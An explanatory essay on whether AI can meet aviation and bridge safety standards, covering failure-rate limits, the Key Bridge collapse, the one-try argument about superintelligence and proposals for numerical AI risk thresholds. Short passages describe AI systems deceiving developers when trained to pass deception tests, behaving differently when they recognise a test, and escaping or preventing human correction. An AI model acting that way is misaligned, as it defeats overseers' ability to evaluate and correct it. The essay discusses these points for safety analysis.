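# Whether AI can be held to aerospace standards of safety

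## What aviation and civil engineering require

Some engineers and researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) should meet the safety standards for airliners and bridges. The argument covers both AI built into dangerous machines, such as the software that steers a driverless car, and general-purpose AI, which answers questions, writes programs and carries out tasks on a computer. For both, the question is how rarely a system must fail before people may rely on it, and how anyone could know that it fails that rarely. Much depends on the actual standards for airliners and bridges, which are laxer than many people suppose in one respect and stricter in another.

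A safety claim can either rule out a failure entirely or limit how often it happens. "This system never does a certain harmful thing under these conditions" is a universal claim, called a safety property, and a single counterexample makes it false. "This system does the harmful thing less than once in a million hours" limits a failure rate, which is how often a system fails per hour, per use or per mile. A failure in the first week would be grounds for suspicion, but the claim about the rate could still be true, and only a long record of hours and failures can settle it. People who say that aircraft "must not fail" usually have a universal claim in mind, but aviation rules mostly limit failure rates, with one large exception.

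### Severity and probability

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every airliner. Section 25.1309 of its airworthiness rules covers the systems on large aircraft, including flight controls and engine installations. The FAA revised the section in 2024, acknowledging in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that its earlier rules had allowed it to certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with a second failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), details one accepted way for a manufacturer to comply.

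The analysis starts from failure conditions, which are dangerous states of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, caused by one or more failures or errors. Engineers list the failure conditions a design could suffer, judge how severe each would be, and show that each is rare enough for its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
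|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

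The last figure, one in a billion flight hours, is the one people quote when they speak of aerospace standards. It applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Engineers calculate the average rate by dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the life of every aircraft of that type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

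The FAA treats the definitions of the words in the third column as the real requirement. A condition is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen even once in the whole service life of all aircraft of the type. The number helps in judging whether a condition meets that definition. The FAA will accept a calculated figure up to about three times the limit, because component failure rates are rarely known precisely. It will also reject a design that meets the number if experience shows that the failure happens.

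### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and afterwards, while certifying Concorde. According to the FAA, they used the accident record of the day to put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours (10⁻⁷) for all system-related catastrophes together. Adding up every hazard on a real aircraft to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

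The computer scientist John Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gets to the same place from the size of a fleet. He imagines a type of aircraft with 100 members, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

If the aircraft has ten subsystems, and each has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are 100 failure conditions to worry about. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of about

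1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A condition exactly at the limit has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in those ten million hours. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. The margin of safety therefore depends on most conditions being well below the limit.

Fleets can also be much bigger than Rushby's. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considered 1,000 aircraft over 30 years and found that a critical system which just met the 10⁻⁹ requirement would still have about a 0.1 chance of failing catastrophically at least once. The paper offered this as evidence that the requirement is reasonable. An aircraft carries many such systems, so accepting a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from each is not overly cautious. By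 the same arithmetic, a hundred failure conditions at the limit would cause an average of about ten catastrophes in a fleet of that size, which is far from what "extremely improbable" ordinarily means. The FAA has nevertheless kept the Concorde figures because it considers the safety that airlines have achieved in service with the whole method, of which the number is one part, to be acceptable still.

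### The failure that engineers must assume

Section 25.1309 requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from any single failure. The FAA tells designers to assume that any one element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. Engineers call this fail-safe design. If the aircraft would be lost when a certain bolt breaks, the design needs a second bolt, even if the manufacturer can show that the first would break only once in a trillion hours.

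This is a universal claim, so a design does not comply if it has even one part whose failure alone would destroy the aircraft. The claim is manageable because it covers only the parts in a design, which are finite in number and which engineers can go through one by one. It does not cover everything that might happen in future flights.

The rule has exceptions. The FAA lets engineers disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it will not occur, but they may not use probabilities to argue this. Separate rules cover engine rotor bursts and propeller debris.

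Designers usually meet the requirement with redundancy. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion, which is well within the probability limit. But if both pumps draw power from one cable that fails once in ten million hours, the chance of losing both is about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit, and nearly all of that risk comes from the cable. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so the two pumps on a shared cable would fail the single-failure rule even before anyone calculated the probability of losing both.

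The 2024 revision also addresses backups that break without anyone noticing, which can leave an aircraft flying for months on its last working part. Manufacturers must now eliminate these hidden failures where practical. Where that is impractical, the FAA accepts a design if inspections or automatic checks keep the chance that the backup is already broken to 1 in 1,000 or less. In a simple case, the remaining part must then fail no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ gives the 10⁻⁹ that the rule requires for the pair.

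### Design faults and software

These calculations apply to parts that break, such as seals that leak and metal that fatigues. Engineers know roughly how often to expect these failures because thousands of similar parts have failed before. The calculations don't cover design faults, which are mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code. A design fault is present in every copy from the first day, so two copies will fail in the same circumstances and the second gives no protection.

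Software has only design faults. It does not age or wear out, as Rushby notes, and a fault causes a failure every time the circumstances that trigger it arise. Nearly any input triggers some faults, while others need an unusual combination of circumstances that may occur once in many years. Because these circumstances have a probability, a program has a failure rate in principle. But no practicable amount of testing before the software goes into use can confirm a rate near one failure in a billion hours, which engineers call ultra-high reliability.

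Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the 10⁻⁹ requirement, as usually quoted, excluded software faults. They argued that if regulators quantify the rest of the risk, it is unreasonable to exempt software, and its makers should have to demonstrate that it meets the figure. They also rejected the suggestion that engineers should avoid the problem by building the same functions in hardware. The faults come from the complexity of what the system has to do, they argued, so equally complex hardware would be just as hard to vouch for.

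For complex systems, aviation authorities instead rely on development assurance, which consists of prescribed reviews, tests and records meant to find mistakes in requirements, design and code. The software guidelines, DO-178 from the standards body RTCA, sort programs into levels by the harm a failure could cause. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, Level B to a hazardous one and Level C to a major one, and the scale runs down to Level E. Under DO-178B, the edition Rushby described and since replaced, a developer had to meet 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. The extra objective at Level A was a stricter test, in which the developer had to show that each condition in a decision could by itself change the outcome.

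This scheme does not measure how often the software fails. Level C goes with failure conditions that may occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵, and Level B with those limited to 10⁻⁷. Rushby was puzzled by how eight more objectives could make software a hundred times safer, and how one more kind of test, which does not measure reliability, could make it a hundred times safer again. DO-178 does not explain this. Its objectives are reasons to believe that the software is correct, and deriving a probability from them is a matter of judgment.

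The probability figures also exclude human error. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign a probability to flight crew mistakes, so manufacturers must show by other means that a crew would notice a failure and could deal with it in time. The 10⁻⁹ figure therefore covers less than its reputation suggests, because it applies only to the risk that engineers can treat statistically. The FAA handles the rest through rules about design, procedure and expert judgment.

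### Margins and target probabilities in structures

Structural engineers know that a beam that holds twenty tonnes will also hold fifteen, and if they are unsure of the load, they can add a safety margin by using a thicker beam. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software allows neither, because its failures usually come from particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some stress that an engineer could identify and provide for.

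Bridges and buildings are safe largely because engineers design them with margins. Under the European structural codes, the Eurocodes, an engineer multiplies the loads by safety factors, commonly 1.35 for the structure's own weight and 1.5 for variable loads such as wind or snow. The engineer then divides the strength of the materials by other factors, typically 1.15 for reinforcing steel and 1.5 for concrete. The design passes if the reduced strength exceeds the increased load.

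The factors are based on a target probability of failure. EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets out the basis of structural design, expresses this target as a reliability index, β. Strength and load are both uncertain, so the margin between them varies, and the structure fails if the margin falls below zero. β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For structures of ordinary importance, the 2002 edition of EN 1990, which a 2023 edition is replacing, recommends a β of 3.8 over 50 years. This corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 14,000. The one-year target is a β of 4.7, or roughly one in a million.

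These notional values are for setting the factors and are not meant to forecast how many buildings will collapse. The calculation excludes gross human error, such as a misread drawing or a forgotten load, much as the aviation figure excludes design faults in software.

### A limit that nobody had checked

American bridge engineers have a numerical limit for one particular danger, a ship hitting a pier. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) introduced the method in 1991, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025). For each pier and each class of vessel, the engineer multiplies five quantities:

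- the number of vessels a year that could strike the pier
- the probability that a vessel goes off course
- the probability that an off-course vessel hits the pier
- the probability that a hit brings the bridge down
- an adjustment for anything that shields the pier, such as an island or a protective structure in the water

The products add up to an annual frequency of collapse. The limit is 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years, for bridges that AASHTO classes as critical or essential, and 0.001, or once in 1,000 years, for other bridges.

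These limits look far looser than aviation's one in a billion mostly because they are per year, while aviation's is per flight hour for each failure condition. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year with a hundred failure conditions, each at the 10⁻⁹ limit, has a yearly probability of catastrophe of 0.0003, which is between AASHTO's two figures.

On 26 March 2024 the containership *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, a critical bridge that opened in 1977. The bridge collapsed and six road workers died. The NTSB then used the AASHTO method to calculate the bridge's annual frequency of collapse and got 0.002921, or about one collapse in 340 years. That was almost 30 times the limit for a critical bridge and nearly three times the limit for an ordinary one. Almost all the risk came from the two piers beside the shipping channel.

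The owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done the calculation. AASHTO had recommended it for bridges built before the 1991 method, but neither AASHTO nor the federal highway agency could require it. Inspectors visited regularly, and in 2021 and 2023 they found the structure in satisfactory condition and the pier protection in place and working. They were looking for deterioration, but the weakness was that ships had grown too large for the design. Years earlier, the same protection had stopped a containership of about a tenth of the *Dali*'s displacement, and the pier's columns had suffered only minor damage.

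Aviation's single-failure rule would have required an aircraft designer to assume from the start that a wire like the one on the containership Dali could come loose. The NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025) traces the ship's first blackout to that one wire. According to the agency's full account, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the blackout stopped a cooling pump, and the loss of cooling pressure shut down the only main engine within seconds. The crew restored power in under a minute. But they had been feeding the running generators from a pump that could not restart by itself, so the generators ran short of fuel and the ship lost power again.

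The NTSB said that the bridge's lack of protection contributed to the collapse and the deaths, and that the owner might have added protection if it had done the missing assessment. The Maryland authority rejects this. In a statement reported by CBS News, it called the collapse "the sole fault of the Dali" and said that the bridge had complied with its federal permits. The NTSB's finding can be right even if the bridge complied, since the permits did not depend on the limit.

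Besides the Baltimore bridge, the NTSB found 68 other American bridges over waters used by ocean-going ships whose owners had no up-to-date risk figure. By November 2025, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses*, the owners had reported 14 of them over the limit and 22 under it, and were still working on the other 32. One of those 32 was the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan, which consultants have since found to be under the limit, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026). American engineers had had an exact limit for tolerable risk and a method for calculating a bridge's risk for more than thirty years, but for dozens of large bridges nobody had done the calculation with current traffic.

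Neither aviation nor civil engineering requires that failures never happen, or claims to be certain that they won't. The NTSB cautions that a bridge whose calculated risk is below the limit can still collapse, and that one above the limit may never do so. The FAA says that its probability figures for aircraft are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable, because the analysis is itself uncertain.

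## The case for demanding almost no failures

Some AI researchers want a stricter standard than aviation's for the most capable AI systems. Their reasoning, put together from several writers, runs like this:

1. To call a system safe is to assert a safety property, which covers every case.
2. One counterexample is therefore enough to refute it, however many successes came before.
3. If the system is capable enough, a single failure could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, so nobody could fix the mistake and try again.
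4. The tolerable number of such failures is therefore zero or very close to it, and the builder has to show that the system is safe before switching it on.

The first two premises hold for any safety property, including one for a lift or a pocket calculator, and they don't establish how much a failure matters. The argument depends mostly on the irreversibility premise. Aircraft manufacturers already bear the same burden of proof.

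### Zero successful attacks

People who defend computer networks try to reduce the number of successful attacks. When an attack gets through, they lose money or data and do better next time. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that with a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, there might be no next time, so the goal has to be that "zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms".

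The same paper calls this goal unachievable. Its timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 includes a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983, a factory robot that killed a man in 2015 and a fatal self-driving car crash in 2016. The paper generalises from these cases that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. It also derives a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system eventually fails, from the longer history of picked locks and broken codes. It concludes that people will at best build a "probabilistically safe system". Human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and nobody could verify that a self-modifying intelligence would keep the values its designers gave it. Any program can also have bugs or run on hardware that breaks.

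The timeline is weak support for such a strong conclusion. It lists failures without counting successes, so it can't show how often AI systems fail. The paper doesn't prove its "theorem", and no safety record could count against it, because if a system hasn't failed yet, the paper advises waiting longer.

### Projects that allow one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, uses the history of engineering to argue for the irreversibility premise. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) begins with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage the battery and accidentally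 overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't correct the mistake. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but don't make it weightless. The link let engineers change the lander's software, but the lander was still out of reach if the link failed.

The Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. AI engineers call this kind of problem distribution shift,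 meaning a difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used.

Yudkowsky also replies to people who expect many tries. He argues that a project can consist of many recoverable steps and still allow only one try as a whole. He imagines a French official in 1929 saying that a war with Germany would allow plenty of tries, since losing one soldier would not defeat France. France could lose many small fights and survive. But its generals expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and the country fell when the advance came faster than they could respond.

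These examples show that one-try projects can fail despite great care, but not how often they do. Viking 1 had only one chance to land on Mars, and it succeeded. A commenter on the essay noted that Germany's plan of attack in 1940 also allowed only one try, and it worked. The odds depend on how hard the task is and how well people understand it. Yudkowsky thinks AI is much worse off than spaceflight in both respects, because developers understand the inside of AI systems much less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

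### What Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy ask for

Yudkowsky does not ask for proof. In the essay he says it misrepresents him to claim that he wants AI to work from pure theory, and he notes that no aerospace engineer offers a mathematical guarantee for a space probe. Elsewhere he has written that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, a risk that no regulator of aircraft or bridges would consider. He argues that present methods cannot meet even that standard, and concludes that nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with them.

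Yampolskiy (2022) sets a much higher standard. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that people can control a superintelligence. In 2016, he and his co-author doubted that a ban could work, because cheap hardware would let small teams build such systems, and they recommended narrow AI, which does one kind of task. By 2022, he wanted governments and researchers to consider moratoriums and partial bans. In its introduction to a recent interview, The Singju Post (2026) describes him as still urging a turn to narrow AI before general superintelligence becomes uncontrollable.

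The 2022 paper also warns against its own conclusion by quoting Yudkowsky's older remark that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which one working design would refute. Researchers who try to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe still think strong guarantees are attainable.

### Comparisons with refineries and airlines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a more numerical version of the case in December 2025. Its author used to assess risks for the oil company ExxonMobil. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* starts from the risk matrix, a grid on which engineers place each hazard according to its probability in a year and the harm it would do. A hazard that is both likely and severe can shut a whole plant. The review gives several examples of the risks that people have accepted:

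| Activity | Highest accepted risk | Who would die |
|---|---|---|
| One hazard at a well-run refinery | About 1 in 10,000 a year | One person |
| One crewed NASA mission | 1 in 270 | The crew, who are volunteers |
| The first atomic bomb, according to the physicist Arthur Compton | 3 in 1,000,000 | Everyone, if the bomb ignited the atmosphere |

In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred. A massive investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, might cut it by another factor of ten. Even a combined thousandfold reduction would only bring 5 per cent down to 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit.

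The review acknowledges that these figures are not strictly comparable. The survey recorded opinions about a whole field of technology, while refineries have years of data on their own equipment. Still, 5 per cent is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit, so even if the experts overestimated the risk a hundredfold, it would still be far above that limit.

The engineer says that nobody can eliminate risk, and wants AI companies to publish their residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. According to the review, companies in mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe to the required level of confidence. This approach sets a strict numerical limit and puts the burden of proof on the builder. It is close to aviation's approach and well short of a demand for zero risk.

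The review also warns about hidden failures, like the broken backups that the FAA's 2024 revision addressed. Developers sometimes test whether an AI will deceive them when it has something to gain. If they respond to a bad result by training the AI to pass the test, they may only make it better at deceiving them, which would hide the failure.

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies with the people who keep American air travel safe. The supplement's *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect* gives the US rate as about one fatal air accident per 20 million flight hours over the past two decades. That is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour from all causes, half the limit that the Concorde regulators set for failures of aircraft systems alone. Accident reports run to nearly 200 pages. In one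 case, investigators traced a broken engine fan blade to a fatigue crack and compared it with a blade that had broken in 2016. They also listed 15 other cracked blades found in engines of the same model between May 2017 and August 2019.

The comparison is meant to make AI companies look careless, and it does. But it is awkward for people who hold the irreversibility premise. Investigators could look for more cracked blades because the accident had left nearly everyone alive and the other engines intact. Aviation owes much of its safety record to such accidents, but nobody would be left to investigate if a superintelligence killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and write that under present conditions no amount of caution would let anyone build a superintelligence safely. They also suggest in a footnote that aviation may be too safe, because looser rules would make flights cheaper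 and draw people off the roads, which might save lives overall.

### Which systems the argument covers

When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the death is irreversible, but the manufacturer can ground the fleet, find the fault and change the software. A company can likewise correct a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The irreversibility premise is therefore false for these systems, and their safety depends on how often and how badly they fail. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker agree, and they put the failures of narrow AI on the same level as ordinary computer security breaches.

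Yampolskiy says that narrow AI can be made safe, at least in theory, because it faces a finite set of choices. His example is a program that plays noughts and crosses. A driverless car also does only one job, but nobody could check every traffic situation it might meet.

Generality by itself also doesn't make an AI system's failures irreversible. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call a system narrow if nobody can move it to a different kind of task without redesigning much of it. The chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, could not sort mail. Today's general-purpose models are general by this definition, because they can move from legal questions to programming without redesign. Yet people have been able to respond to their failures so far. A better test of whether a failure would be irreversible is whether the system could stop people from correcting it.

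Readers of Yudkowsky's essay arrived at a similar test, that a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. One reader had asked whether "one shot" was just another name for extinction, which is always irreversible. Another answered with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If there is time to send a second mission after the first one misses, the first is not a critical try, even though the asteroid imposes a deadline. Launching a superintelligence could be critical by this test, because it might stop people from building a better one.

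### Gradual growth and early failures

Critics of the one-try argument reply that AI capability grows in steps, so developers will see weaker systems fail first and can learn from them. Yudkowsky answers that gradual change can still be too fast. When Germany invaded France, its battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them. He also argues that any experiment people can be sure of surviving differs from the situation they are worried about, and so is a poor test of it, like lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

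A capable AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is a difficulty Mars probes don't have. One commenter imagined a space capsule whose software contains a variable that equals 1 during every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. If engineers could not read the code that used this variable, they would learn little about the real flight from a hundred perfect tests.

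The AI safety researcher Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but he expects work with weaker AIs to change the odds substantially. Developers can study these systems' faults, use them to do safety research and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps will depend on how long developers have with the weaker systems and how closely those resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks the essay does nothing to settle how useful such preparation would be, and that seems right. Yudkowsky makes a good case that some failures would be final, but he relies mostly on analogies to argue that earlier experience would not carry over.

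A little evidence from small satellites suggests that earlier launches help mainly when the new satellite closely resembles the old ones. A former aerospace engineer in the discussion reported that until about 2009 roughly half of all cubesats, small satellites that teams build from standard parts, either never made contact after launch or stopped working within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 per cent. The engineer credited this largely to serious companies that launched many copies of one design, and to parts that had already flown.

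Developers could also try to make a critical try less critical or less of a first. Monitoring and backup defences might keep a failure survivable, and realistic rehearsals might make the real event more familiar. The commenter who suggested this still expected several critical tries, as each generation of AI helped to build the next, and the risks add up. With a one-in-three chance of failure at each of two independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is

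1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, keeping the total risk over ten tries to 1 per cent would require a risk of about 0.1 per cent per try.

### If every system eventually fails

If failure really is certain, it becomes hard to explain why anyone should work on safety. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate the problem with a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, only let her fall from higher up, so a friend should refuse. The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

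- A serious safety failure, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
- Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not work on AI safety. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. They exempt aircraft maintenance checklists from the argument, since these don't make aircraft more dangerous over time. At least one writer has seriously drawn the conclusion. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American, cites Yampolskiy's 2022 paper as showing that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. Yampolskiy rejects this use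 of his work. In the paper, he calls for more safety research and says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, though this is hard to reconcile with his remark about partial safety.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that early failures teach people how to avoid later ones. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This answer assumes that the climber learns nothing from falling, which is the point in dispute. They admit they have no decisive argument against the view that a bad enough first fall would end all climbing.

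The premise that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. A system with a constant 1 per cent chance of failing each year has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and if it runs for long enough it will almost surely fail. In that sense Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are right about "eventually". But suppose that people halve the yearly risk every year, starting from 1 per cent. The total risk over all future years is then at most

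1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

The system always carries some risk, but it will probably never fail. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could keep improving like this, because every precaution depends on fallible people and each gain in precision is harder than the last. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineers and institutions, and it does not follow just from the fact that every system carries some risk. Anyone who would accept a total risk of 2 per cent, or of 3 in a million, is no longer demanding zero risk and needs a reason for choosing that number.

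## The case for a numerical limit on risk

Another group of researchers accepts that every AI system will carry some risk and wants governments to decide how much is too much. Aviation and nuclear regulators already do this. They limit the probability of a given harm, set stricter limits for more severe harms, and require the builder to show that a design stays within them. For AI, such a limit is called a risk threshold, and nobody would be allowed to build or use a system that exceeds it.

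The best-known advocate of a numerical limit is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In remarks to NDTV, he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". According to the columnist Tanit Koch, he argues that developers should have to show, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strict limit. For this to work, engineers need a way to calculate the risk, and somebody with authority has to choose the limit.

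### How engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites two American limits for nuclear power. A reactor design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans face. For example, if 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, a plant may add no more than 5 deaths per 10 million people. The core-damage limit applies to each reactor separately, so 400 reactors at the limit would average one damaged core every 25 years.

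Nobody can check a figure like that by waiting for reactors to melt. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear and chemical plants. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. List the paths to harm. A reactor might lose its outside electricity supply, or a cooling pipe might break.
2. Estimate each event on each path. Suppose the plant loses outside power once in ten years, the backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and in a tenth of those cases the operators don't restore power in time.
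3. Multiply along the path. Here 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 gives 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 a year.
4. Add up the paths. If the broken pipe contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁵.
5. Compare the total with the limit. It is below 10⁻⁴, so the design passes.

The estimates also have to allow for common-cause failures, such as a flood that cuts the outside power and damages the generators too.

### Adapting the method to AI

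*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with a neural network. Developers also keep changing AI systems after release, and a capable system may cause harm in a way that assessors have not listed. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

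Its adaptation mostly changes the first two steps. Assessors first list the system's features, including its capabilities, knowledge and available tools, to look beyond the dangers people usually talk about. They trace how each feature could lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from harms to the features that might cause them. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the entries into a report card, to be compared with a limit that someone else has to set.

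The total covers only the paths that somebody thought of. This is also true of a reactor, but nuclear engineers have decades of accidents and near misses to draw on. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving ample room for unforeseen risks, but it's hard to see how anyone could work out how much is enough.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to cybercrime. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. It does this with and without the AI system, and the difference is the harm that the AI adds. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 7 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly harm is $700 million. If an AI system raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the harm rises to $960 million, $260 million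 of which is due to the system. The paper then adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they can download.

The real inputs are much less certain. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI system that raised the total by 0.2 per cent would do an extra $1 billion of damage a year, which nobody could detect in so rough a figure. The researchers say they chose the attack volumes and success probabilities themselves, for illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. AI that automates AI research could make a loss of control more likely, but they had no specific path to harm from which to calculate a risk, so they propose a limit based on the speed of AI progress.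 The method therefore works best for a common and mostly financial harm, and gives no figure for the dangers that worry Yudkowsky and Russell most.

### Proposals for setting the limit

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators choose both the categories of risk and the limit for each. A developer would then have to show that it stays below every limit, using evidence about the model's behaviour, its internal workings, its training and the company's own practices. The paper gives examples:

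- 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, for cyberattacks that threaten national security, and for AI escaping human control
- 1 in 10,000 for serious harm from misinformation or from discrimination
- 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power

Wasil and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations, but the examples show how much a regulator would have to decide. The limits have no time period, and 1 in 100,000 a year is far stricter than 1 in 100,000 a day. They also apply to each developer separately, so if fifty developers were at the limit for biological weapons, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000. And a loss of control that might end in human extinction has the same limit as a national security crisis, although the approach is supposed to require lower probabilities for greater harms.

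*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) separates the choice of a limit from the test of whether a system meets it. It proposes that a public authority set in advance the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of input variation the system must handle. The developer then runs statistical tests that put an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if this bound is no higher than δ.

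Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake. They set δ, the allowed failure rate, at 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among the conditions that could make the camera fail, such as glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. They weight the failure rate in each condition by how often the car meets it. If the camera faces strong glare for 1 per cent of its hours, and fails in glare at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, glare uses up 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁸ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or half the allowance.

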